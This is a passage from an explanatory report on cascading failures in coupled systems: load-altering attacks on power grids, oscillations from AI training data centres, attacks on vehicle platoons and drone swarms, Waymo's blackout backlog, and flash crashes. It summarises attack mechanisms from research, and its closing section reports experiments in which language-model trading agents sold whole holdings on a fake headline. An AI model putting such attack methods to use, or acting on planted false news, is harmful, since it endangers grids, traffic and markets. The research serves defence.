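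Huang and colleagues reached their reassuring result by assuming that every protective device works and that the hijacked appliances are spread evenly. They also tested an increase in demand followed by a larger decrease, and the frequency levelled off at 61.7 hertz. The test counted as a success for the protections because generators disconnect immediately only at 61.8 hertz. But under the same settings, generators also disconnect after 30 seconds above 61.6 hertz, so the grid would have had little time to recover.

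Repeating the attack could use up the load available for shedding. Huang and colleagues estimated that this would take at least five rounds, and each round would cut off some of the appliances the attacker controls.

### A better-informed attacker

In *MaDIoT 2.0*, Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah (2022) agreed that the protections usually withstand an evenly spread attack, but asked what would happen if the attacker concentrated on the places where the grid was weakest at the time of the attack.

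Weakness here means a small margin against voltage collapse. Frequency is nearly the same throughout a connected grid, but voltage varies from place to place. If demand in one area jumps, distant generators may be unable to deliver enough power over long lines, and the local voltage falls. Ordinary load shedding then helps little, because it spreads the cuts across the grid instead of concentrating them in the area short of power.

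Researchers simulated a 39-node model of the New England grid over a day in five-minute steps. The attacker controlled 150,000 devices of 3 kilowatts each, together equal to about 7 percent of the normal load. In the attack they describe in detail, voltages collapsed within seconds and a blackout followed after about ten seconds. The same grid recovered from the two earlier types of attack.

The attack's success depended mostly on how well the attacker knew the grid. There are 9,139 ways to choose three of the 39 nodes, and only the best five or six gave a reasonable rate of success, so an attacker choosing at random would almost certainly fail. The best targets also changed during the day. Errors of 5 percent in the attacker's data on generation and consumption reduced the attack's performance by about 26 percent.

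In a nine-node test grid, the better of two rules for choosing attacks had an F-1 score of 93 percent, while both earlier methods scored zero. The F-1 score combines the share of recommended attacks that cause a blackout with the share of possible blackouts that the rule finds, so it does not measure the chance that an attack launched at an arbitrary moment succeeds.

Shekari and colleagues also tested changing load shedding so that it first disconnects customers where the voltage is falling fastest. With this change, the grid recovered in the attack they show. The remedy still needs testing against ordinary faults, because relays that cut off the wrong area could make those faults worse.

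The two results are compatible because one covers evenly spread attacks on a large real grid and the other targeted attacks on a small test grid modelled in more detail. It is still unclear whether targeting works as well on a grid with thousands of nodes.

### How much load must be secured

All three studies mainly simulated sudden switching. *Analysis of IoT-Based Load Altering Attacks Against Power Grids* (Lakshminarayana, Adhikari and Maple, 2020) compared sudden switching with load that follows the grid's frequency. In a 39-node test grid, 200 megawatts of frequency-following load in one place caused growing oscillations, while switching the same amount once caused a minor deviation that the grid soon corrected. Location also mattered, since only one of the 29 places tested made the grid unstable at that strength.

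An operator can use the condition K > D to calculate how much load to protect. To respond with strength K to frequency deviations of up to ω_max in either direction, an attacker must control 2 · K · ω_max of load, because the load has to both rise and fall. In the one-generator example, if ω_max is 1 hertz, an attacker needs 40 percent of the load to reach K = 20. If attackers could control half of all load, the operator would have to secure at least 10 percent of the total, for example by encrypting commands to the appliances.

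In a large grid, the amount of load that must be secured depends on where the load is. Testing every combination of places soon becomes impossible, because the number of combinations doubles with each added pair of a target and a place where the attacker measures frequency. Lakshminarayana and colleagues instead calculated how strongly each pair affects stability separately and added up the effects. Their estimate of the attack strength at which the grid becomes unstable was within 4 percent of the exact value in all five cases they list. A standard optimisation method can then find the smallest amount of load to secure in each place. In a six-node test, oscillations died out even when the attacker used all the unprotected load.

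Their equations leave out load shedding, so they show when oscillations start to grow but not how much damage follows. *Analysis of Cascading Failures Due to Dynamic Load-Altering Attacks* (Goodridge, Zocca and Lakshminarayana, 2023) added protective disconnections and looked for attacks that set off at least one. Such attacks are rare in a grid that can withstand the loss of any single component, so the study used a search method that skips over harmless cases. The search examined 100,000 proposals and produced a sample of about 16,500 harmful attacks. Because the method steers towards harmful cases, the ratio of these numbers is not the success rate of attacks.

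The grid was vulnerable both to small load changes in quick succession that followed the frequency and to very large changes at long intervals. The small, frequent changes were most dangerous during peak demand and in areas that generate much more or much less power than they use. Goodridge and colleagues measured a cascade by the total power of the loads and generators that disconnected. This total includes load shedding that works as intended, so a large cascade is not necessarily a blackout.

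### What the attacks on Ukraine exploited

The best-known real attacks on a grid did not work through the loads it serves. On 23 December 2015, attackers gained control of the computers of three regional electricity distributors in Ukraine. According to Huang and colleagues' summary, 30 substations lost their connection for three hours and about 225,000 customers lost power. In December 2016, a second attack cut off part of Kyiv for more than an hour.

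In both cases, the attackers used the operators' own control systems rather than manipulating customers' demand. The summary describes no growing oscillation or spreading overload, and the 2015 blackout came directly from the substations that went out of service. These attacks show that outsiders can cut off electricity remotely, but not that they can destabilise a grid through its loads.

### AI training as a rhythmic load

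Data centres that train AI models are a more concentrated kind of load. During training, thousands of processors repeatedly compute at the same time and then pause to exchange results. Even without an attacker, their power use rises and falls with each round, often at frequencies close to those at which generators naturally swing against one another.

Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, simulated seven 1-gigawatt data centres in a 179-node model of the western North American grid. The data centres made up 11.5 percent of the load, and a fifth of their capacity fluctuated with AI work. The frequency at the most affected generator varied over a range of about 0.2 hertz. Halving the generators' inertia increased that range to more than 0.4 hertz.

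The size of the swings depended less on low inertia, however, than on whether the grid had a natural rhythm that matched the data centres' own. When Ko and Zhu replaced seven generators with renewable sources, inertia fell even further, but the swings became smaller than in the original grid because the replacement had removed the matching rhythm. The frequency range was also smaller, at about 0.1 hertz, in a model of part of the eastern grid, which had no unstable mode near that rhythm.

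Spreading the data centres across the region did not help either, because it excited more of the grid's natural oscillations than clustering them did. Ko and Zhu had expected a cluster to cause the largest swings. Clustering did cause other problems, including low local voltage.

The test grids probably exaggerate these results, because both had unstable modes before the researchers added any data centres, and a working grid could not operate for long in that condition. The comparisons between cases are therefore more useful than the sizes of the swings. In the clearest comparison, smoothing the data centres' power use by 50 to 90 percent reduced the oscillations much more than increasing the generators' damping by 20 to 80 percent.

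### Rented workloads that run in step

Many data centres rent computers to large numbers of customers. Engineers have usually assumed that such a facility draws steady power because the power use of its jobs rises and falls at different times. If N equal jobs have unrelated timing, their combined power swing is typically about 1/√N of what it would be if they rose and fell together, so 100 jobs produce about a tenth of the full swing.

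In *Rented Oscillations*, Alexakis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined when this assumption fails. They modelled a facility using measurements of a processor running a training job, and compared three ways of dividing the same average demand. The swings are measured from peak to trough, as a share of average demand.

| Work in the facility | Swing |
|---|---|
| One job, or many jobs that an attacker coordinates | 58% |
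| Many jobs with widely spread rhythms | 12% |
| Three large jobs with 40% of demand, the rest widely spread | 29% |

Nobody coordinates the jobs in the last case, which Alexakis and colleagues consider the most typical of a real rented facility. A few large jobs cannot reliably cancel one another, and jobs with similar cycle lengths repeatedly line up. Two jobs with cycles of 1.0 and 1.1 seconds, for example, line up every 11 seconds. If two jobs have identical cycles, the offset between them never changes, so their starting times alone determine whether they cancel or reinforce each other.

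An attacker could exploit this by renting many machines and starting their jobs together. Each job would look like ordinary, if inefficient, training. The attacker would pay for the load instead of hijacking hundreds of thousands of appliances, though a larger swing would cost more.

The researchers tried a small version on one of the world's 20 most powerful supercomputers, with its owner's permission. They made several of its computers switch between high and low power in a regular rhythm. The voltage in a laboratory about a kilometre away, connected through the same substation, began to vary in the same rhythm, over a tiny range of 0.2 volts. The researchers controlled only a small share of the machine, which also has batteries and flywheels to smooth its demand. The trial showed that coordinated computing can affect the supply outside a facility, but it did not come close to endangering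 a grid.

The evidence for greater harm comes from simulation. In a 68-node test grid, a data centre with an average demand of 420 megawatts caused swings in one generator up to about nine times as large as a simple calculation predicted. The generators have controllers that normally damp such swings, but the controllers' output is limited. Once a swing pushes them to the limit, they cannot respond further, so the effective damping falls as the oscillation becomes large. Removing the limits eliminated the extra swing. The simulation reduced the inertia of the most affected generator to 70 percent of its usual value to make the effect clearer, so the factor of nine is not typical. Throughout, the data centre was forcing the oscillation on a stable grid.

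The proposed remedy uses the same control over timing. The operator slightly lengthens the pauses in some jobs until all the jobs follow a common rhythm or multiples of it, then delays each one so that its peaks coincide with the others' troughs. In a simulation of 100 jobs running in step, this reduced the average swing from 30.7 to 4.6 megawatts. For the three large jobs in the table, the average swing fell only from 26.6 to 17.3 megawatts, although the part of the swing near the grid's most sensitive rhythm fell by 88 percent.

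They also tested the method on 20 real computers, whose combined power use they scaled up to represent a gigawatt facility in a simulated national grid. Retiming reduced the swing in demand by 84 percent and the resulting swing in a nearby generator's frequency by 70 percent. In a separate simulation with two data centres in different cities, one had to slow its work by 6 percent to match the other.

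Retiming works less well for irregular jobs. It kept its full effect when the timing varied randomly by up to 3 percent, but at 10 percent it removed only 40 to 50 percent of the oscillation's energy. The operator also needs the authority to delay customers' jobs. The tests covered random irregularity but not a customer who deliberately shifts a job back after each correction. The operator might have to restrict or stop such a customer's job. A companion method can identify the jobs that contribute most to a swing, but not whether anyone intended it.

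Alexakis and colleagues also cite a real case in which a data centre caused sustained 14.7-hertz oscillations in the network of the American utility Dominion Energy. These were much faster than the rhythms of the training jobs in their study, so the case confirms that data centres can make a grid oscillate, but not that this mechanism was responsible.

### Two weak attacks on a small grid

A data centre with its own solar panels and batteries can form a microgrid, a small local network with far less inertia than a national one. The panels connect through inverters, which produce alternating current and whose control settings strongly affect stability. *AIDC Microgrid Vulnerability Assessment Under Computing-Power Coordinated Attacks* (Yu, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who changes some of these settings within their permitted limits and also sends unusually computation-heavy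 requests to the AI service.

The requests change how much power the data centre draws and therefore how it interacts electrically with the inverters. In simulations, neither attack alone caused sustained oscillations, but at certain times the two together made the frequency deviate from normal by more than 20 percent. As a rough analogy using the one-generator equation, if the damping is 20 and each attack removes 12, either attack alone leaves 8, but the two together leave −4.

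The timing depends on sunshine and computing demand, which determine the microgrid's margin. When Yu and colleagues applied the combined attack outside the vulnerable periods, the oscillations stayed limited. The attacker also needs access to the inverters' controls and to live electrical measurements, which is much more than an ordinary customer of the AI service has. The generators in the study by Huang and colleagues disconnect when the frequency is about 4 percent too low, so a microgrid with similar protection would probably shut down before the deviation reached 20 percent.

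## Disturbances that grow along vehicle platoons and drone swarms

A platoon is a line of automated vehicles that drive close behind one another while a leader sets the speed. Short gaps save fuel by reducing air drag and let a lane carry more traffic. They also couple the vehicles tightly, because each must respond when the one ahead brakes. Disturbances in a platoon can grow from one vehicle to the next as well as over time, as swings in a power grid do, so a slight change of speed at the front can lead to hard braking at the back. Drone swarms have a related weakness because each drone steers by the positions its neighbours report.

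### How a platoon keeps its spacing

Each follower measures the gap ahead with radar or a similar sensor. A simple rule for its acceleration is

a = P · e + R · v

Here e is the gap minus the target gap, and v is how much faster the vehicle ahead is going. P and R set how strongly the follower responds to each. Suppose the vehicle ahead speeds up and slows down f times per second. The follower does the same, but its swings are A times as large, where

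A² = (P² + R²u) / ((P − u)² + R²u), with u = (2πf)²

A platoon is string stable if A is at most 1 at every frequency, so that no disturbance grows from one vehicle to the next. With a fixed target gap, a platoon using this rule is never string stable, because A is above 1 whenever u is below 2P. Slow disturbances therefore grow whatever the value of R. *Analyzing Attacks on Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control (CACC)* (2017) cites the same limit for sensor-only platoons with fixed gaps.

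With P = 1 and R = 1.7, a disturbance that repeats about every 8.4 seconds grows the most, by a factor of 1.2 per vehicle. After ten vehicles it is 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2 times as large, so if the leader's speed varies by 1 km/h, the tenth follower's varies by more than 6 km/h.

Designers can solve this by making the target gap grow with speed, or by having each vehicle broadcast its acceleration by radio so that the follower can add it to its own. The table compares these designs for vehicles that carry out every command instantly.

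| Design | Largest growth per vehicle | After ten vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed gap, sensors only | 1.20 | 6.2 |
| Fixed gap, radio without delay | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Fixed gap, radio 0.1 seconds late | 1.15 | 4.1 |
| Gap that adds 0.51 seconds of travel, sensors only | 1.00 | 1.0 |

An attacker who merely delays honest messages by a tenth of a second can therefore make this platoon string unstable.

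### One hostile vehicle

If each vehicle responds only to the one ahead, a hostile member disturbs only those behind it. In many designs, each vehicle also responds to the one behind, which creates a feedback loop between neighbours. For two such vehicles, the damping of the gap between them is the sum of their R values. If the honest vehicle has R = 1.7 and the hostile one sets its R to −2, the total is −0.3, so any small swing in the gap doubles about every 4.6 seconds. A hostile load that follows a grid's frequency has a similar effect.

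*Security of Vehicular Platooning* (Dadras, 2019) examines this attack in longer platoons, building on work Dadras first published with two colleagues in 2015. The hostile vehicle changes its own control settings and then moves back and forth at a frequency that makes the platoon resonate. It doesn't need to send false messages, because the other vehicles respond to movements that their sensors measure correctly.

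In one simulation, a hostile vehicle at the back of the platoon made the others oscillate until they crashed into the leader after about 27 seconds. The attacker could also have caused a crash by accelerating, but building up the oscillations first could, on average, make the speed difference at impact 60 percent higher and the energy 160 percent higher. Dadras also found that an attacker can make a platoon unstable while it remains string stable, or the reverse, so designers have to check both kinds of stability.

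Altering one vehicle does not always destabilize a platoon. *Secure Event-Triggered Control for Vehicle Platooning in the Presence of Modification Attacks* (2023) calculates a safe range for the control settings and notes that a platoon can stay stable even when one or several vehicles' settings fall outside it. In the two-vehicle example, a hostile setting of −1.5 would leave a damping of 0.2, and the swings would still die out. But in simulations of several proposed control algorithms, Dunn (2015) found that attackers could force the vehicles around them to oscillate endlessly.

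Sajjad (2017), in *Autonomous Highway Systems Safety and Security*, tested such an attack on four small physical robots driving round a one-metre-radius circle at 0.25 metres per second. The third robot in line was the attacker. With an ordinary two-way controller, it split the platoon. A controller designed to withstand disturbances kept the group together but allowed a few collisions. When Sajjad added perfect detection of the attacker, each robot could concentrate on keeping its distance from the neighbour on the attacker's side, and there were no collisions.

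Real detectors make mistakes, and a few collisions occurred in Sajjad's simulations when the detector missed the attack. The robots also relied on motion-capture cameras instead of their own sensors, and moved far more slowly than cars. The experiment therefore confirms the basic mechanism on real machines, but provides little evidence of how often an attack would succeed on a motorway.

Sajjad also looked for the best strategy for an attacker who must weigh damage against effort. Under most of the assumptions tested, that strategy caused neither collisions nor instability. Cars respond sluggishly to rapid commands, so large swings require a slow oscillation, which the optimal attacks did not produce.

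### False messages

An attacker can use radio to affect a follower without moving unusually. Suppose a vehicle travels at constant speed but reports that it is accelerating at 2 metres per second squared. With the rule above and P = 1, the follower closes in until the gap is 2 metres too short, where its response to the short gap cancels its response to the false report. If the normal gap is 4.5 metres, only 2.5 metres remain for emergency braking.

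*Assessment of Cyberattack Detection-Isolation Algorithm for CAV Platoons Using SUMO* (2025) describes this kind of dangerously short gap as one possible result of false messages. Other possible results are that a vehicle drops so far back that it leaves the platoon, or that speed changes grow along the line, wasting time and fuel.

### What the defences cost

When a vehicle's radio data is suspect, the vehicle can fall back on its own sensors, but it then needs a gap that grows with speed. *Resilient Control of Platooning Networked Robotic Systems via Dynamic Watermarking* (2021) points out that larger gaps reduce the fuel savings that justify a platoon. They also reduce road capacity. Sajjad's simulated cars were 4.5 metres long and drove 4.5 metres apart at 25 metres per second. A continuous line at that spacing would carry 10,000 cars an hour. At the same speed, a gap of 0.51 seconds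 is 12.8 metres, which cuts the flow to about 5,200 cars an hour.

In *A Communication Security Game on Switched Systems for Autonomous Vehicle Platoons* (2021), the platoon can switch to a fallback controller that keeps each vehicle stable but weakens string stability. The platoon must therefore spend a minimum time under its normal controller to undo the effect. An attacker who could repeatedly provoke the switch might prevent this recovery.

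A plausibility check compares messages with what the vehicle's own sensors detect. If the vehicle ahead reports that it is accelerating but the gap is shrinking, the follower ignores the report. The check has to tolerate measurement error, so it can miss small falsehoods. *Constraining Attacker Capabilities Through Actuator Saturation* (2017) proposes limiting how much radio messages can change a vehicle's acceleration. In the example above, a limit of 0.5 metres per second squared would reduce the follower's error from 2 metres to half a metre. But it would also weaken the follower's response to a genuine warning of hard braking.

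Lyons, Boldrer and Ferranti (2026), in *Distributed Attack-Resilient Platooning Against False Data Injection*, aim to avoid this trade-off. Their controller allows arbitrarily small gaps and guarantees no rear-end collisions, even if the attack goes undetected. The guarantee covers platoons of identical vehicles that all know the intended speed and spacing.

These defences mostly depend on working sensors. *Assessing Cybersecurity Risks and Traffic Impact in Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) considers the worst case, in which an attacker has compromised both the radio and the sensors, so falling back on the sensors offers no protection.

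### False positions in drone swarms

In a typical swarm, each drone repeatedly measures its position, shares it with the others and calculates its next movement. The control algorithm adds together a velocity towards the destination, one away from obstacles and nearby drones, and one towards distant neighbours to keep the formation together.

These aims can conflict. Suppose an obstacle pushes a drone to the right at 1.5 metres per second, while a neighbour on the left attracts it at 0.2 metres per second for every metre of excess distance. At 5 metres of excess distance, the pull is 1 metre per second, so the drone still moves away from the obstacle. If the neighbour's false position adds another 5 metres, the pull doubles to 2 metres per second and the drone moves towards the obstacle.

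Attackers can create such an error with false satellite-navigation signals, known as GPS spoofing. In *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*, Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2026) searched for cases in which spoofing one drone makes others crash. An earlier testing tool, SwarmFlawFinder (2022), looked for weaknesses that a hostile outside drone could exploit. Yao and colleagues note that introducing such a drone is costly for an attacker and that intruder detection can stop it.

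Their original tool, SwarmFuzz (2023), found a successful attack in an average of 48.8 percent of simulated missions that used Vicsek, a well-known swarm control algorithm. It found none in missions that used another algorithm, Olfati-Saber. A newer search method did find attacks on Olfati-Saber, which showed that the earlier result reflected a weakness of the tool and not the safety of the algorithm. The table gives the newer method's success rates, based on 100 simulated missions for each combination of swarm size and position error.

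| Drones | Vicsek, 5 m error | Vicsek, 10 m error | Olfati-Saber, 5 m error | Olfati-Saber, 10 m error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28% | 49% | 61% | 75% |
| 10 | 42% | 65% | 87% | 99% |
| 15 | 83% | 94% | 97% | 100% |

Larger swarms were more vulnerable because they were denser, leaving drones less room to avoid one another. The Vicsek algorithm prioritised the formation, and drones hit obstacles. The Olfati-Saber algorithm prioritised avoiding collisions, but this did not make it safer. In one case, a drone flew into another that had stopped in front of an obstacle, hemmed in by its neighbours.

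The percentages are the share of missions in which a search found at least one harmful attack, so they overstate the chance that an arbitrary attack would work. With five drones and a 10-metre error, the original tool found a harmful attack in 49 percent of missions, while a random search found one in only 8 percent. The simulated attacker also knew the control algorithm, the planned route and the position of the obstacle.

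Plausibility checks for single drones often ignore position errors below 10 metres because ordinary GPS errors can be that large. Ignoring these errors is usually safe when a drone flies alone, but not when neighbouring drones steer by its reported position. A stricter check would raise more false alarms, and wider spacing would reduce the number of drones that can work in the same area.

Yao and colleagues also mention a real incident in which 46 drones crashed during a show in Hong Kong after interference blocked their GPS signals. Jamming can affect many drones directly, so the incident does not show that one drone's error spread to the others.

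### Estimating the risk after a first failure

When one member of a team fails, an operator needs to know which others are in danger. In *Incremental Risk Assessment for Cascading Failures in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Systems*, Liu, Pandey and colleagues (2026) calculate this for agents trying to agree on a meeting time despite random disturbances and delayed messages. An agent fails if its time differs too much from the group's average.

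Their method starts with how strongly the agents' deviations tend to vary together. When agent k turns out to deviate by y, the estimate for agent j changes as follows:

new mean = mⱼ + (c/sₖ²)(y − mₖ)

new variance = sⱼ² − c²/sₖ²

Here m is an agent's expected deviation, s² is the variance of that deviation, and c is the covariance between the two agents' deviations, all calculated from the failures already known. Suppose both agents have an expected deviation of 0 and a variance of 1, their covariance is 0.6, and a deviation of more than 4 minutes counts as a failure. Before any failure, agent j's chance of failing is about 1 in 16,000. If agent k is 4 minutes late, agent j's expected deviation rises to 2.4 minutes, its variance falls to 0.64, and its chance of failing rises to about 1 in 44.

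The calculation can be updated after each new failure without starting over, which makes it fast enough for large teams. Liu and colleagues measure the danger by the average size of the worst deviations, such as the worst 10 percent, rather than by the probability of failure alone.

The topology, or pattern of links, determines how the risk spreads. In a chain, the risk is highest near the failed agent and declines with distance. If every agent communicates with every other, all the remaining agents face the same risk, whichever one failed. The increase for each may be small. In a group of 20, one agent that is 4 minutes late changes the expected deviation of every other by only 0.21 minutes. But with links of equal strength, a chain of 20 agents can tolerate about five times as much delay as the fully connected group before it becomes unstable.

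Delay also sets a lower limit on the variance of the agents' times, whatever links are chosen, and halving the delay halves that limit. These calculations assume random disturbances. An attacker's false report need not follow the same statistics, so the estimated risks could be wrong during an attack.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis there, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm it was safe to proceed, and requests rose so sharply that a backlog formed.

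Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's transport regulator that its cars had no notable difficulty for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars began sending far more requests than usual, and some waited at intersections for an answer. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. More than 96 percent of these stops ended when the car drove on by itself. The total includes stops caused by ordinary traffic, so not every stop was a car stranded at a dark signal.

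*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the effects on other services. The city identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers spent more than two and a half hours on 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, mostly on hold. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. The agency cautions that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

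The power cut disabled the traffic lights and also disrupted the remote help that the cars needed to manage without them. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that Waymo disclosed at a later city hearing that about 70 remote staff were available at any one time for its entire fleet. The same report describes cars losing contact with their base when the mobile network failed, whereas Waymo's filing attributes the delays to the surge in requests.

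There are also signs of a feedback loop. Waymo acknowledged that waiting cars added to the congestion, and that congestion and stationary vehicles caused some of the stops. An analysis published by Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and remote staff treat each car separately. The published figures do not show how much of the disruption came from this feedback.

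Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power, so that they ask for confirmation less often. The second change makes the cars less dependent on remote staff but also removes some human checks at dark intersections. Waymo cars were involved in gridlock again in 2026, during Fourth of July celebrations. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that the mayor then called for statewide standards for driverless vehicles during major events and emergencies.

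## Triggering sell-offs among trading algorithms

Many trading programs sell when prices fall, so an attacker who pushes a price down, or makes programs expect a fall, may start a sell-off that continues without further effort. In a sell-off, traders need the same few buyers at once, much as Waymo's cars all needed the same remote staff during the San Francisco power cut.

### How a price fall feeds itself

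Falling prices trigger several kinds of automated selling. A stop-loss order sells a holding once its price drops to a set level. Trend-following programs sell when the price has been falling, and lenders sell the shares of borrowers whose collateral has lost too much value. Each sale uses up some of the waiting offers to buy, which lowers the price and may set off more sales.

Suppose each fall of 1 percent induces sales that lower the price by a further g percent, so that g is the loop gain. A first shock of s percent then leads to a total fall of

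s + sg + sg² + … = s/(1 − g)

A shock of 1 percent grows to 2 percent if g is 0.5 and to 10 percent if g is 0.9. If g reaches 1, the sum grows without limit. A larger g also makes the fall last longer. With g at 0.5, the first three terms account for 88 percent of the total, but with g at 0.9, the first ten account for only 65 percent.

This formula leaves out buyers who return when prices look cheap. If each 1 percent fall also attracts purchases that raise the price by b percent, the total fall becomes s/(1 − g + b). With g at 0.9 and b at 0.4, a 1 percent shock causes a 2 percent fall. If the buyers then withdraw, the same shock causes a 10 percent fall, even though the sellers behave as before. The formula also treats g as constant. In practice, g rises when few offers to buy remain, because each sale then moves the price further, and it falls once the programs have nothing left to sell.

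### The crash of 6 May 2010

Worries about European debt had already unsettled American markets that day. Buyers were becoming scarce well before the crash, according to *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, a joint report by the CFTC and SEC, which regulate US futures and share markets. In the most important market, for E-minis (futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index), waiting offers to buy had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30 p.m.

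Two minutes later, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". It finished in 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of as many contracts had taken the company more than five hours.

| Time in New York | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund's program starts selling |
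| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 of the contracts they have bought, and the price falls 3 percent |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings, and the price falls another 1.7 percent |
| 2:45:28 | The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) pauses E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then recovers |
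| About 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

High-frequency traders use programs that buy and sell very quickly and rarely hold much for long. As these traders passed contracts back and forth, trading volume rose, and the fund's program sold faster in response. For example, if 1,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells 9% of that number, or 90, in the next. If fast traders then pass the same contracts around until the volume reaches 5,000, the program sells 450, even though no new buyer has appeared.

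Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, examined every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before it. They identified the 16 most active high-frequency accounts and a larger group of slower market makers, who also buy and sell throughout the day. The two groups' combined holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. The high-frequency traders' holdings also moved with prices in much the same way during the fall as on the previous days. The crash therefore didn't require these programs to malfunction or change their behaviour. They had never held large positions for long, and on 6 May too few other buyers were ready to take the contracts from them.

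The role of the fund's program is disputed. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) reports an analysis by Nanex, a market data company, which found that most of the fund's sales came after the price had hit bottom. The official figures are consistent with this timing, since the program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and sold the remaining 40,000 later. But even 35,000 was almost six times the peak combined holdings of the fast traders and market makers. Nanex also argued that the program only placed offers and waited for buyers, but a study that Kirilenko and colleagues cite found that half of its orders were market orders, which sell immediately at the best available price.

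The fall spread to shares through arbitrageurs, who bought the cheap futures and sold the corresponding shares. At many firms that normally quote prices for shares, programs paused automatically after sharp price moves. Some firms then offered to buy fewer shares or withdrew completely, and orders to sell at any price were matched with placeholder bids as low as one cent. Accenture's shares fell from about $40 to one cent and recovered within four minutes. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent above or below those before the crash.

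### How much did Navinder Sarao contribute?

A spoofer places large orders, intending to cancel them before anyone can accept them. Some trading programs treat an excess of contracts for sale over contracts sought by buyers as a sign that the price will fall. If buyers and sellers each have 1,000 contracts waiting, a false offer to sell another 1,000 makes it look as if twice as many contracts are for sale as buyers want. The programs sell, and the spoofer can then buy at a lower price and cancel the false offer.

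*Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) tested spoofing in 1,160 simulated trading days. Spoofing was profitable and harmed the programs that read the waiting orders. Traders who ignored those orders gained, probably because the harmed programs had been exploiting these traders.

Navinder Sarao, a London trader, used a program that kept large false sell orders a few price steps from the current price. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), these orders were worth about $170 million to $200 million on the day of the 2010 flash crash and made up 20 to 29 percent of all waiting sell orders. Sarao cancelled them at 2:40 p.m. New York time, a minute before the steepest fall began. In a settlement of more than $38 million, he admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders, which regulators had linked to the loss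 of buyers. He also pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

The admission does not establish how much the spoofing contributed to the crash. In *The Flash Crash* (a different paper from Kirilenko's, with the same main title), Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) measured how prices moved after changes in the waiting orders on 34 trading days. They estimated that false orders of Sarao's usual size and position lowered the price over the next five seconds by at most 0.0135 basis points (hundredths of a percent). The fall just before the pause was about 500 basis points, roughly 37,000 times as large. Similar order imbalances had appeared on several days in late April and early May without a crash.

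Arithmetic also suggests that much of the imbalance would have existed without these orders. BrokeAndBroker's *FULL TEXT Criminal Complaint in USA v. Sarao Flash Crash Case* reproduces the prosecutors' claim that waiting sell orders outnumbered buy orders by more than two to one by early afternoon. If the ratio was exactly two to one and Sarao's layered orders made up a quarter of the sell orders, removing them would have left it at 1.5 to one. Sarao had placed other false orders, so this calculation understates his share of the sell orders.

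The estimate by Aldrich and colleagues averages over mostly ordinary days, so it could miss an effect that appeared only when buyers were already scarce. They acknowledge that nobody can rule out that programs reacting to the false orders drove some buyers away. Sarao probably made a fragile market slightly worse, but the evidence that he caused the crash is weak. Aldrich and colleagues also argue that even if the crash would not have happened without him, nobody, including Sarao, could have foreseen it. He successfully manipulated the E-mini price on at least 12 days between 2010 and 2014, and a crash of this kind happened on only one of them.

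### One false message, many readers

Attackers can trigger a sell-off by forging news, without placing any orders. On 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow Jones share index fell by about 1 percent in roughly two minutes, and the S&P 500 companies briefly lost about $136 billion in market value. Prices recovered within a few more minutes, once the news agency and the White House had denied the report.

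Many observers blamed programs that scan the news for alarming words. But people also read the message, and the speed of the fall alone is not enough to determine how much of the selling was automatic. The quick recovery suggests the sustaining effect was weak that afternoon. The same message might have done more damage in a market as short of buyers as the one in May 2010.

False news moved prices long before trading algorithms were common. In 2000, a fake press release cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion in market value in 16 minutes. Wang and Saxena (2026) recount this hoax in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* and use it to test whether language-model agents are any harder to fool.

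### Experiments with language-model traders

Wang and Saxena gave one model each from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google a shareholding to manage and showed them a fake headline. All three sold the whole position, and they did the same in response to the Emulex press release.

The researchers then built a simulated market with hundreds of agents that made the same decisions as the models. With 400 agents, one fake headline crashed the market in every run. Each agent sold its entire holding in a single order, and all the orders arrived within one decision cycle, so new buyers had no time to appear between them.

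A second experiment had no attacker, but the market suffered a crash about as large as the one in 2010. The crash deepened from 9.2 to 17.3 percent when 400 agents used a model that sells as prices fall. The formula above gives roughly this result if each 1 percent fall triggers sales that lower prices by another 0.47 percent.

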